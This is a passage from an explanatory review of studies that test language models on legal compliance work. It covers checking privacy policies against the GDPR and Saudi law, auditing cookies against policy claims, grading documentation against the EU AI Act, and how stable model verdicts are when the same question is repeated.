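The older tool is AutoCompliance for Article 13, PolicyChecker for the two articles together and PolicyLint for contradictions.

The Article 13 percentages all fit a test of 100 decisions, ten per policy, with 25 positive cases. The positives are probably missing disclosures, because otherwise these large companies' policies would lack three-quarters of the required disclosures, which is unlikely. If so, GPT-5.2 with the short prompt found all 25 missing disclosures and wrongly flagged three others, while AutoCompliance missed 15 and wrongly flagged seven. GPT-5.2 made one more error with the detailed prompt than with the short one, too small a difference to show that either prompt is better.

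AutoCompliance learned typical wording from a set of training policies, so it can fail on unusual phrasing. In one policy, the company promised to verify users' identity before "granting you access to your personal information". The models detected the implied right of access, which AutoCompliance missed.

The detailed prompt made a much bigger difference when the two articles were checked together. This check separates disclosures that every policy needs from those that depend on circumstances, and also covers the legal basis for using the data. GPT-5.2 did worse than PolicyChecker without the prompt's definitions and far better than it with them. Aryal and colleagues argue that people without expertise can now outperform the specialised tools, since on every task at least one model did so with the short prompt. But such a person would have had to choose Gemini for this check and GPT-5.2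 for the best result on Article 13, without knowing the scores in advance.

The older tools still have some advantages. In summarising data practices across all ten policies, the tool PoliGraph had a precision of 98.2%, higher than any model's, though it found only about half of what it should have. The tools also cost nothing per policy, while the experiments with the two models cost about $350. Aryal and colleagues therefore recommend combining the tools with language models.

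Ten policies are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if a model finds 25 gaps out of 25, its true recall could be as low as 87%, or lower still if gaps in the same policy tend to be equally easy to find. The policies also all come from popular apps, most of them from large companies. A small shop's policy may be shorter, badly organised or copied from another country, and the study doesn't show how the models would handle it.

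### Why contradictions are harder to find

A policy contradicts itself if, for example, it contains both "we do not collect any personal information" and "we collect your email for correspondence". PolicyLint flagged five contradictions, all in Shein's policy, and none were real. The models flagged 126 across their four settings, of which 22 were real.

The size of the search explains much of the gap between these results and the GDPR scores. The Article 13 check involved about 100 decisions, and a quarter of them were positive. The ten policies contain 1,956 sentences, which form at least 190,000 pairs when each sentence is paired only with others in the same policy. Together, the models found 18 distinct contradictions. A reviewer who wrongly flags one pair in a thousand will raise about 190 false alarms, far more than the number of real contradictions if there are only a few dozen.

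Deciding whether two statements conflict can also take careful interpretation. In its policy, TikTok promises not to share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", meaning adverts based on a person's activity across different services. Elsewhere the policy allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The researchers counted this as a contradiction because the broader permission might include the forbidden kind of advertising, but a lawyer for TikTok could argue that the specific promise limits the general permission. When in doubt, the researchers counted a reported contradiction as false, so the precision figures may be slightly too low.

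Other false alarms were plainly wrong. With the short prompt, one model flagged a contradiction in WhatsApp's policy because it names an Irish company as the provider for European users but directs privacy questions to an American one. The detailed prompt reduced such errors by defining a contradiction, but its definition questionably includes cases in which a company says it collects a broad category of data but not one item within it. For example, a company does not contradict itself by saying that it collects personal information but not fingerprints.

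The models rarely made up quotations. Between 92% and 98% of the sentences they quoted closely matched the policy, and the researchers traced the rest to shortened or merged quotations. Someone who checks only whether the quotations are real would therefore accept most of the false alarms.

Recall is also low. Fifteen of the 18 contradictions turned up in only one of the four settings, which suggests that others remain undiscovered. GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt had the best precision but found only five of the 18, so its recall was at most 28%. Its precision was calculated from only 19 reports, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 12% to 49%. Adding a worked example to the prompt didn't help. The models had similar trouble finding flaws planted in contracts, where they also weren't told what problem to look for.

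### When the experts' answers are wrong

Each of these scores depends on the people who wrote the correct answers. Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026) used a model's answers to check their own in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*. They examined 100 online shops operating in Saudi Arabia, which has fully enforced its Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) since 2024. They found privacy policies for 91 of the shops and checked whether each one covered four items: how long the shop keeps data, the right to have data destroyed, the right to a copy, and a way to complain.

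Two privacy researchers answered the questions, mostly working independently and then discussing their differences until they agreed. Before these discussions, their kappa was 0.71. GPT-5, released in 2025, then answered the same questions. It matched the agreed answers in 298 of 364 cases, or 82%, and the researchers looked into the other 66:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The researchers had made a mistake | 4 |
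| The model had made a mistake | 2 |
| The model read the policy or question more strictly | 40 |
| The model read the policy or question more leniently | 20 |

The researchers' mistakes were mostly oversights. They missed a statement in a policy of 5,930 words, and another in a policy divided into 26 collapsible menus, where the browser's search couldn't find the hidden text. In a third case, they recorded a general right to have data destroyed, although the policy granted it only to users who disagreed with changes to the policy. Two people had agreed on each of these answers, so agreement between experts doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In both of its mistakes, the model treated general contact details in a page's footer as a way to complain about data protection.

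However, 60 of the 66 disagreements were about interpretation. The question on copies asked whether users could obtain one "in a readable and clear format", a phrase from the Saudi law. The researchers accepted policies that offered a copy without repeating the phrase, but GPT-5 generally did not, which caused 31 disagreements. Agreement on this question was only 58%, but it could have been as high as 92% if the researchers had also required the phrase. The low score therefore mostly reflects a choice about how to interpret the question, and is weak evidence of how well the model reads policies.

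In other cases the model was too lenient, apparently because it applied European law. Under the GDPR, the right of access includes a right to a copy. Saudi law treats these as separate rights, so a policy that mentions only access doesn't clearly meet the requirement. A model that performs well on one jurisdiction's law may wrongly apply it in another jurisdiction without any sign of uncertainty.

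A label in such a test can be wrong because someone overlooked a sentence, and rereading the policy fixes that. A label can also be debatable because the question allows two readings. Resolving this takes a clearer question or a legal ruling, since adding annotators would only show how opinions are split.

Alashwali and Alhuzali rechecked only the answers on which they and the model disagreed. This can only raise the model's score, which rose from 82% to 83%. If they and the model had both missed the same sentence, the mistake would still be in the data. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the answers on which they agreed.

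### Disclosures that are present but vague

The Saudi policies also show that a policy can include a required item without telling customers much. Of the 42 policies that covered how long the shop keeps data, only eight gave a specific period. The rest used criteria such as "as long as necessary". Saudi law accepts criteria in place of a period, but a customer learns almost nothing from that wording. Of the 51 policies that offered to destroy data on request, 42 gave no time limit for responding. The researchers assessed these details by hand and used GPT-5 only to check whether each item was present.

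Cory and colleagues tried to have models find the exact words that make each disclosure. Models first annotated 200 privacy policies from Android apps, and six experts corrected the annotations, producing 25,260 labelled phrases. Two people reviewed each passage, and a panel settled their disagreements. Starting from a model's suggestions saves time, but reviewers may overlook phrases that the model missed.

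The researchers then compared eight models, all now superseded, counting a phrase as correct if its label was right and its wording and meaning were close enough to the experts' version. GPT-4o did best overall. After reviewing its own work in a second pass, it had an F1 of 0.80 for the company's name and 0.86 for the company's contact details. No model scored above 0.41 for the source of the data or 0.39 for how long the company keeps it, partly because these disclosures tend to be long sentences with conditions, so a model can find the right sentence but mark the wrong part of it. The second pass generally found more disclosures but also added false ones.

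Even a perfect score would not show whether a disclosure is adequate, because the labels record which item a phrase addresses and whether the company affirms or denies the practice, but not whether the disclosure is partial or vague. For example, "for six months" and "as long as necessary" would both count as a retention period. Judging adequacy would require either more checklist questions, such as whether the policy gives a number, or a reviewer to decide whether the wording is clear enough.

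### Comparing the policy with the website

A complete and precise policy can still be untrue. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) compared what companies claim in their policies with the cookies their websites set. Cookies are small files a site stores in the visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to track people across sites. The study covered 998 websites, 602 of them subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data.

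GPT-4o read the privacy policies and recorded, among other things, whether each company claimed to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells a site not to sell or share the visitor's data. California's privacy law requires the companies it covers to obey this signal. On 100 policies, the model agreed with the researchers' hand labels 97% of the time. In an earlier check of three models, 2% to 5% of the outputs contained invented content, such as opt-out procedures that didn't exist. The researchers added checks to catch these errors.

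An automated browser then visited each homepage under six privacy settings, including one with the signal switched on. Among the companies subject to the law, 163 claimed to honour the signal, and Dawoud and colleagues had cookie data for 151 of them. On 43 of these 151 sites, the signal did not reduce the number of advertising cookies. That is 28% of the sites, but the researchers report 39% because they count only the 110 sites that set advertising cookies both with and without the signal. Their count leaves out any site where the signal removed every advertising cookie.

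They found a similar gap for claims about selling data. Of 187 sites that set cookies and whose owners said they didn't sell personal data, 95 set advertising cookies involving third parties as soon as the page loaded. Sites with thorough and usable policies set as many advertising cookies as the median site.

These mismatches don't prove a violation. A cookie can be present without any sale of data, and a company might obey the signal by restricting what its partners do with the information. Dawoud and colleagues present the mismatches as leads for an investigator. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that involved undisclosed tracking and ignored opt-out signals.

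Some of the leads may also come from the model misreading policies. Of the 269 sites that were subject to the law and set third-party advertising cookies on loading, the model classified 26 as having policies that disclosed no data collection. If it wrongly classified 3% of the 269 policies this way, about eight of the 26 would be errors. An investigator can quickly rule out such errors by reading the policy, but needs access to the company's own systems to find out what it does with the data collected by cookies.

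## Judging technical documentation against the EU AI Act

Unlike most items on a privacy-policy checklist, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly require a judgment about whether the provider has done enough. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, and accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level. After finding the right paragraph in the documentation, a reviewer still has to decide what those words require of the system described.

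### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring, or if it is part of a product that other EU law already sends to an independent body for checking. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, explain that the provider's technical documentation has to show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. AIReg-Bench, the test by Marino and colleagues, covers five of these seven articles:

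| Article | What the provider has to do | Common failing in the test documents |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Leaves continuing checks to the customer |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Reports a gap or bias without fixing it |
| 12, record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Doesn't log the steps between input and output |
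| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Has no stop button or clear information on risks |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and maintain it | Lacks fallbacks or active monitoring |

The last column comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Marino and colleagues used to summarise the comments of their legal experts.

There is little guidance on how strictly to read these articles. Marino and colleagues noted that no court had interpreted the Act and that the technical standards meant to make it more concrete were unfinished. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so rulings on them are probably years away.

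### Why a checklist can't settle what is "sufficient"

A checklist can cover some of the Act's documentation duties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for providers of hiring systems. For one item, the provider writes down the versions of the software the system uses, and a reviewer can check the answer by looking for version numbers. For another, the provider says whether the documentation contains all the information needed to assess compliance. The reviewer still has to answer the original legal question to check that.

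Article 10 has the same problem. Marino and colleagues print one of their test documents in full. It describes SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional system that predicts road hazards for a city's traffic control centres. Most of its training data comes from wealthy central districts. The outer neighbourhoods, many of them suburban or poor, contain about 35% of the area's roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The system's risk scores for incidents in these neighbourhoods are 17% lower on average. The provider noticed this, gave the scarce data more weight, tried unsuccessfully to generate artificial data, and added a warning to the system's operating documentation.

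This system could easily pass a checklist drawn from Article 10, because the provider looked for bias, identified the gap and took measures against it. It is still unclear whether the data is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and no fixed threshold would work for every system. Suburban roads may have fewer accidents, in which case 12% of the reports could be about right. If the city uses SafeRoute only in the centre, as one paragraph of the document suggests, the gap in suburban data hardly matters. If the city relies on it everywhere, the low scores could delay warnings in poorer neighbourhoods.

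Three legal experts graded SafeRoute's compliance with Article 10 at 2, 3 and 3 on the test's scale from 1 (worst) to 5. The expert who chose 2 said that "Article 10 has few brightline requirements", so it was unclear how bad a system had to be to deserve a 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a 3, reasoning that the provider had documented the problem thoroughly but hadn't solved it.

### How a model wrote the test documents

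Providers seldom publish their technical documentation, and paying experts to write realistic examples would have cost too much. Marino and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write 120 excerpts. They chose it over larger models mainly for its price. The excerpts cover eight uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, grading students, monitoring exams, hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services. The model worked in three stages:

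1. It invented AI systems for each use, with a name, a provider, a purpose and a plausible type of machine learning.
2. It received the text of one article and thought up subtle ways in which the system could breach it. For each breach it had to quote the words of the article at issue and state the standard an expert would apply.
3. It wrote the part of the technical documentation that deals with that article, following a profile that told it whether and how the system fell short. It had to show the breach through facts and could not comment on whether the system was lawful.

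The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Their first, shorter prompts had produced violations that were far too obvious. Experts also graded how realistic each finished excerpt was, and 77% of those grades were 4 or 5.

The steering only ensured variety in the excerpts. The label is the experts' median grade, so an excerpt written to contain a breach can still count as compliant if the experts consider the breach minor.

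### How far the experts agreed

The six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. All listed regulation as a specialism, but only two specialised in AI regulation. They attended a training session, spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt and wrote a short explanation of every grade. They could look things up but were not allowed to use language models.

Marino and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

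$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two grades for the same excerpt. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole set. If the experts always agree, $D_o$ is zero and alpha is 1. If their grades for the same excerpt differ as much as random ones do, alpha is 0. A common measure of disagreement on a numerical scale is the squared difference between the two grades.

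The experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. $D_e$ is about 4.4 when calculated from the published counts of grades using squared gaps, so an alpha of 0.651 implies a $D_o$ of about 1.5, or a typical gap of 1.2 grades between two experts who read the same excerpt. The credit-scoring excerpt with grades of 1, 5 and 5 has an average squared gap of 10.7, more than twice what random grades would produce. That excerpt concerned Article 9, though on average the experts disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15.

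Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who graded 0.92 lower than the others on average and one who graded 0.60 higher. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. This suggests that the experts agreed fairly well on which documents were better, but less well on how good a document has to be, which the Act doesn't settle either. Marino and colleagues kept all the grades because removing annotators after seeing the results could have made the labels look more reliable than they were.

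### Ten models against the experts

The models received the same excerpt, system description and article as the experts, and nearly the same instructions, but they could not look anything up. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average bias, in grades | Graded above the experts | Graded below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
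| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
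| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' median grade on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was one grade off on 41. The published averages imply that it was two grades off on the other seven, and that it was too generous on only two of those.

The alpha of 0.651 measures how well individual experts agreed with one another, whereas Gemini's kappa of 0.863 measures its agreement with the experts' median, which removes much of their individual strictness or leniency. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini was more reliable than the experts. To find out whether Gemini could replace one of the experts, one would have to compare both with the remaining experts.

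Specialised legal models did worse. Saul-54B, an open model trained on legal texts, had a kappa of 0.596, and the smaller Saul-7B had 0.183. Both are small compared with the leading general models, so the result doesn't show that legal training is useless.

### Why leniency matters more than average error

A person will usually recheck a document that a model grades too low, but may not recheck one that it grades too high. The documents in this test describe systems that decide who gets a job or where an ambulance goes first, so a missed violation can harm people who never see the documents.

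Kappa and average error do not show how often a model grades too high. Grok 3 mini and o3 had nearly the same kappa, and Grok's grades were slightly closer to the experts' on average, off by 0.59 of a grade compared with 0.66 for o3. But Grok graded 42.5% of the excerpts too high, about twice o3's share. An office that chose between them by kappa or average error would pick the model more likely to approve documents that don't comply.

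The effect of lenient grading is clearest for o3 mini. Marino and colleagues converted the grades into passes (4 or 5) and fails (1 to 3), and o3 mini's F1 score for finding compliant excerpts was 0.736. Because the model graded only two excerpts below the experts, it can have failed at most two that they passed. Its F1 score therefore implies that about 40% of the excerpts it passed had failing grades from the experts. Some of these were doubtful cases rather than clear breaches, since a 3 means a moderate probability of compliance.

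Leniency is easier to correct if a model ranks the documents in the right order. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the experts, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order, was 0.842, the second highest after Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.856. An office could therefore use GPT-4o with a stricter pass mark, such as 5, after testing that mark on documents its own lawyers had graded.

The most lenient human annotator had a bias of 0.60, not far below o3 mini's 0.74. But an office can offset one lawyer's leniency by giving a document to three lawyers and taking the median, as Marino and colleagues did. If it gives every document to the same model, nothing offsets the model's leniency.

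### Asking the model to be harsher

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to be strict. The standard instructions asked for grades that were "rigorous but fair". Marino and colleagues tried three variations on GPT-4o:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | Average bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ("rigorous but fair") | 0.775 | 0.458 | 0.558 |
| No instruction on tone | 0.759 | 0.492 | 0.575 |
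| "Harsh but fair" | 0.722 | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Standard, without the text of the article | 0.654 | 0.583 | 0.717 |

The harsh instruction removed most of the bias but made the grades less accurate. Under the standard instructions, GPT-4o's grades were too high by a total of 61 points across the 120 excerpts and too low by a total of 6. Under the harsh instruction, the totals were 46 and 31. The average bias shrank largely because the larger errors in the low direction offset those in the high direction. GPT-4o's rank correlation also fell from 0.842 to 0.791, so changing the pass mark would not fully recover the lost accuracy.

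Withholding the text of the article did more harm. It raised the total excess to 78 points and hardly changed the shortfall, so GPT-4o was even more lenient when it had to rely on what it had learned of the Act in training. A reviewer without the exact requirements may be more easily satisfied by documentation that sounds thorough. Including the article in the prompt is an easy precaution.

### What the test leaves out

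The instructions for inventing violations ruled out those based on "lies or missing details". Each violation had to be a fault in the system that its documentation reveals, and GPT-4.1-mini had to present all the decisions an assessor would need. The SafeRoute document therefore describes the skew in the system's data, gives its size, and reports that attempts to correct it were insufficient. A real provider might describe the same facts more favourably or leave them out.

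AIReg-Bench therefore tests whether a model can weigh a shortcoming that the provider has disclosed. It provides little evidence of whether a model would detect that the documentation never mentions suburban data. The results on contracts and privacy policies suggest that detecting omissions is a separate skill, and that models are often worse at it.

The excerpts are also short and deal with one article each. The SafeRoute excerpt has five paragraphs, all about data. In a complete file, the warning about suburban neighbourhoods might be in the operating manual, 80 pages from the description of the training data, and the reviewer would have to connect the two. A weakness under one article can matter for another. For example, unrepresentative data is a reason for closer human oversight. Experts interviewed by Marino and colleagues said real assessments often involve a long exchange between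 lawyers, engineers and regulators, in which an assessor can ask for whatever is missing.

A language model wrote all the documents, so they may follow the wording of the articles more closely than an engineer's notes would, which makes the relevant facts easier to find. One annotator praised the SafeRoute excerpt for headings that track the legislation.

### Evidence from 2026 models and real documentation

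There don't seem to be any published AIReg-Bench scores for models released in 2026. The closest evidence, from related tasks, does not show how much more accurate or less lenient models' compliance verdicts have become.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues applied their tool to the public documentation of two real systems, one that ranks job applicants' CVs and one that outlines organs in medical scans. GPT-6 Astra extracts facts from the documentation and turns the Act into requirements specific to each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 checks those requirements against the law. The tool doesn't judge whether the systems comply.

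The real files were far less complete than the synthetic ones. The tool looks for 44 facts that help decide how the Act applies, and the documentation didn't establish 38 of them for the first system and 39 for the second. Few providers would think to mention some of these, such as whether their system involves a practice the Act bans. But the gaps affected the outcome. The tool classified the scan software as high-risk. Of five experts in AI ethics, three agreed, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell.

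The experts also graded 37 of the generated requirements, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Both the model and a majority of the experts judged all 37 correct and complete, so the result doesn't show whether Opus can catch incorrect or incomplete requirements. On clarity, the model agreed with the majority in 31 cases, whereas approving every requirement would have matched the majority in 35.

The same grades show a weakness of Krippendorff's alpha. Pairs of experts agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement was correct enough to pass, yet alpha was −0.13. Nearly all the grades were 4 or 5, so two grades drawn at random barely differed, and even small disagreements about the same requirement were as large as chance would produce. Alpha is informative only if the documents vary in quality, as they do in AIReg-Bench.

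*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) tests a tool that compares descriptions of AI systems with five laws and bills, including the AI Act, in under two minutes and for about $3. The tool's scores for how far a system violated a provision had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the consensus of legal experts. The correlation was higher, at 0.76, for its scores of whether a provision was relevant, which fits the idea that finding the applicable rule is easier than applying it. Yang and colleagues also report that 87% to 94% of the scores were within one point of the experts'. Such figures tend to overstate how well a model does. On AIReg-Bench, answering 3 every time would come within one point of 54% of the experts' individual grades.

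Current models know the Act well. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 met every criterion on about 89% of 110 questions about the Act when it could search the web or retrieve excerpts from the law. Only two of five assistants built for such work scored better overall. Some of the errors are debatable. Two of the most frequently failed questions asked whether certain auxiliary tools, such as one that removes duplicate records, count as high-risk in a listed area like hiring. The marking scheme required a clear "no" and rejected "not necessarily". But under the Act, any system in those areas that profiles people is high-risk, so the cautious answer is arguably better.

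Questions of this kind test knowledge of the law. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) also tests whether a model can classify a system's risk, find the relevant articles and answer questions about them. A model could do well on these tasks and still too readily accept what a provider writes about its data as sufficient.

### Breaking the law into fixed questions

One can ask a model a series of narrow questions and combine the answers with a program, rather than ask the model for an overall verdict. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the GDPR and the AI Act. Its system reads a short description of a situation and returns "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable".

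The researchers sorted the GDPR's provisions into four levels. The first covers whether the law applies at all, the second special situations such as children's data, the third ordinary provisions, and the fourth general principles. The model receives the text of each provision and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". If the levels conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. For example, a user's consent normally makes it lawful to process their data, but if the user is a young child, the special rule overrides the ordinary one and requires a parent's consent.

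For the AI Act, Li and colleagues copied an online questionnaire with ten multiple-choice questions, such as whether the organisation is a provider or only uses the system. Each combination of answers leads to a fixed result. In their version, eight of the questions have a "none of the above" option.

This design makes missing facts visible. ContextLens records every "not sure" and "none of the above" answer for a person to follow up, whereas an ordinary prompt lets the model fill a gap with an unstated assumption. If the answers to the GDPR questions show no legal basis for an activity, the program returns "prohibited", because Li and colleagues consider it worse to permit a violation than to flag a lawful activity. A fixed rule like this counters leniency more predictably than telling a model to be harsh.

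The results differ sharply between the two laws:

| Model | AI Act: direct question | AI Act: ContextLens | GDPR: direct question | GDPR: ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 87.5% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 83.1% |
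| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The gains on the AI Act are partly circular. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the test cases in *PrivaCI-Bench* by going through the possible answers to the same online questionnaire. They had GPT-4o write a story to fit each set of answers and took the questionnaire's result as the correct label. ContextLens asks the model those questions and applies a copy of the questionnaire's rules. A high score shows that the model can recover the answers from the story, but not that the questionnaire represents the law correctly.

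On the GDPR, ContextLens lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). These models answered "not sure" more often and sometimes abandoned a correct answer as they reasoned further. The rule of prohibiting by default explains only part of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 56 more cases wrong with ContextLens than without it, but the default rule decided only 31 cases and got 17 of them wrong. All the GDPR scores look better than they are, because 76% of the cases are violations, so a system that prohibited everything would score 76%.

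The GDPR labels are also doubtful. The violations come from real enforcement cases, but many of the "permitted" cases come from companies' privacy policies, which the researchers assumed to be lawful. One such case describes how Microsoft told users about changes to its privacy policy. Gemini found no legal basis in the description for the data processing, so ContextLens answered "prohibited", which counted as an error. Li and colleagues concede that this answer may have been right.

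The recorded gaps also don't help much in deciding which verdicts to distrust. The three models examined found at least one missing fact in 98% to 100% of the cases, with an average of five to seven per case, so a reviewer can't use the presence of a gap to decide what to check first. The models also disagreed about what was missing from the GDPR cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.21. Two graduate students with legal training still endorsed every model's list almost completely, but they were judging whether each list was plausible, and several different lists can be plausible for the same vague description.

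Fixed questions also leave out much of what AIReg-Bench tests. The online questionnaire determines whether the Act bans a system or which duties apply to it. It can label a high-risk hiring tool "permitted" even if the provider has done nothing about biased data. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found the same limitation when they examined 12 such tools, apparently including the one that ContextLens copies. The tools covered risk classification fairly consistently, but covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity much less consistently. Tao and colleagues recommend the tools only for early orientation and warn that relying on them could give a false sense of compliance.

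A longer questionnaire could include those duties, but a question such as "Is the training data sufficiently representative?" would still leave that judgement to the model. The designers could ask narrower questions instead, such as whether each district's share of the data matches its share of the roads. They would then have to decide for themselves how large a difference is acceptable, and the right limit depends on where the city intends to use SafeRoute.

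## Changes of verdict under repetition, rewording and framing

Experts can reasonably disagree about whether SafeRoute's training data is "sufficiently representative". The same model can also pass the documentation one day and fail it the next. The worse verdict may result from chance or from how the request was phrased, and the provider has no way to tell.

Researchers measure this with a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when nothing of legal importance has changed. It takes a slightly different form in each of four tests:

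| What changes | What the flip rate counts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often two runs of the same request give different verdicts |
| The wording of the question | How often an answer differs from the model's usual answer to that question |
| The user objects, without new facts or law | How often the model reverses its verdict |
| The framing of the document, but not its facts | How often the verdict differs between versions |

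Some verdicts flip on repetition alone, so the other three flip rates mean little unless they are compared with the repetition rate. A low flip rate also doesn't make a reviewer good, since a reviewer who marks every document compliant has a flip rate of zero.

### The same question asked again

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability $p_i$ for every candidate. A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts these probabilities before the model picks one:

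$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If "compliant" has a probability of 60% and "non-compliant" 40%, a model at temperature 1 picks them at those rates. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "compliant" rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. A model at temperature 0 should therefore give the same answer every time.

Language models often give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly, even at temperature 0. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into five paragraphs, with changed names and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question at temperature 0. They call a model unstable on a question if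 even one of the 20 answers differs from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | How often two runs differ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4% to 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5% to 27% |

The last column gives a range for the flip rate, which is the chance that two runs picked at random give different answers to the same question, averaged over all 500 questions. The middle column is not a flip rate. Two runs differ 10% of the time if a model gives one answer 19 times and the other once, and 53% of the time if it splits ten to ten. The low end of the range assumes the first split for every unstable question, and the high end assumes the second. GPT-4o's true rate is probably in the lower part of its range, because many of its unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest.

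The companies don't publish enough about their systems for anyone to be certain what causes the flips. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest the cause may be tiny rounding differences, which can arise when different servers handle a request or when processors add the same numbers in a different order. If two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

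A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only different weight given to the competing interests. This suggests that flips occur on close questions, but the set of questions differed from model to model. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. A flip is therefore only weak evidence that the law is unclear.

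*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models than those three on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When the models saw the facts and the legal question but no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time, depending on how long it could reason. GPT-5.1 did so 89% to 93% of the time, and the least consistent small model did so 71% of the time. If a model departs from its usual answer in a share $m$ of runs, two runs on the same case will disagree between $m$ and $2m(1-m)$ of the time. For GPT-5.1 on its lower reasoning setting, that is 11% to 20%.

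Current models can also change their verdict on questions that look factual. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether the maker of a glucose meter had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Of five runs on the same day, two gave opposite verdicts and three answered "Cannot determine". The two opposite verdicts cited different studies in the same document, so the runs probably diverged in finding the evidence, before judging it. This is a single illustrative case, and the paper does not report which verdict was right.

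Outside law, researchers have measured how often model graders, which are models that score other models' work, change their verdicts when asked again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times at temperature 0. Its average flip rate was 6.4%. All the flips came from ten prompts, on which two runs differed about a third of the time, and the overall winner was the same in every run.

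A regulator who wants a rough count of how many of 1,000 policies comply could accept flips like these because they mostly cancel out, but a company whose fine depends on one run could not. An office could store the first verdict and return it whenever anyone asks again, which would help an auditor retrace what happened. On a close question, though, the office would keep returning a verdict that was reached by chance.

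### The question in other words

In a US insurance case, the appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The parties disputed whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models learn from so much text that they can show how ordinary people use words. If so, small changes in the question shouldn't change the answer.

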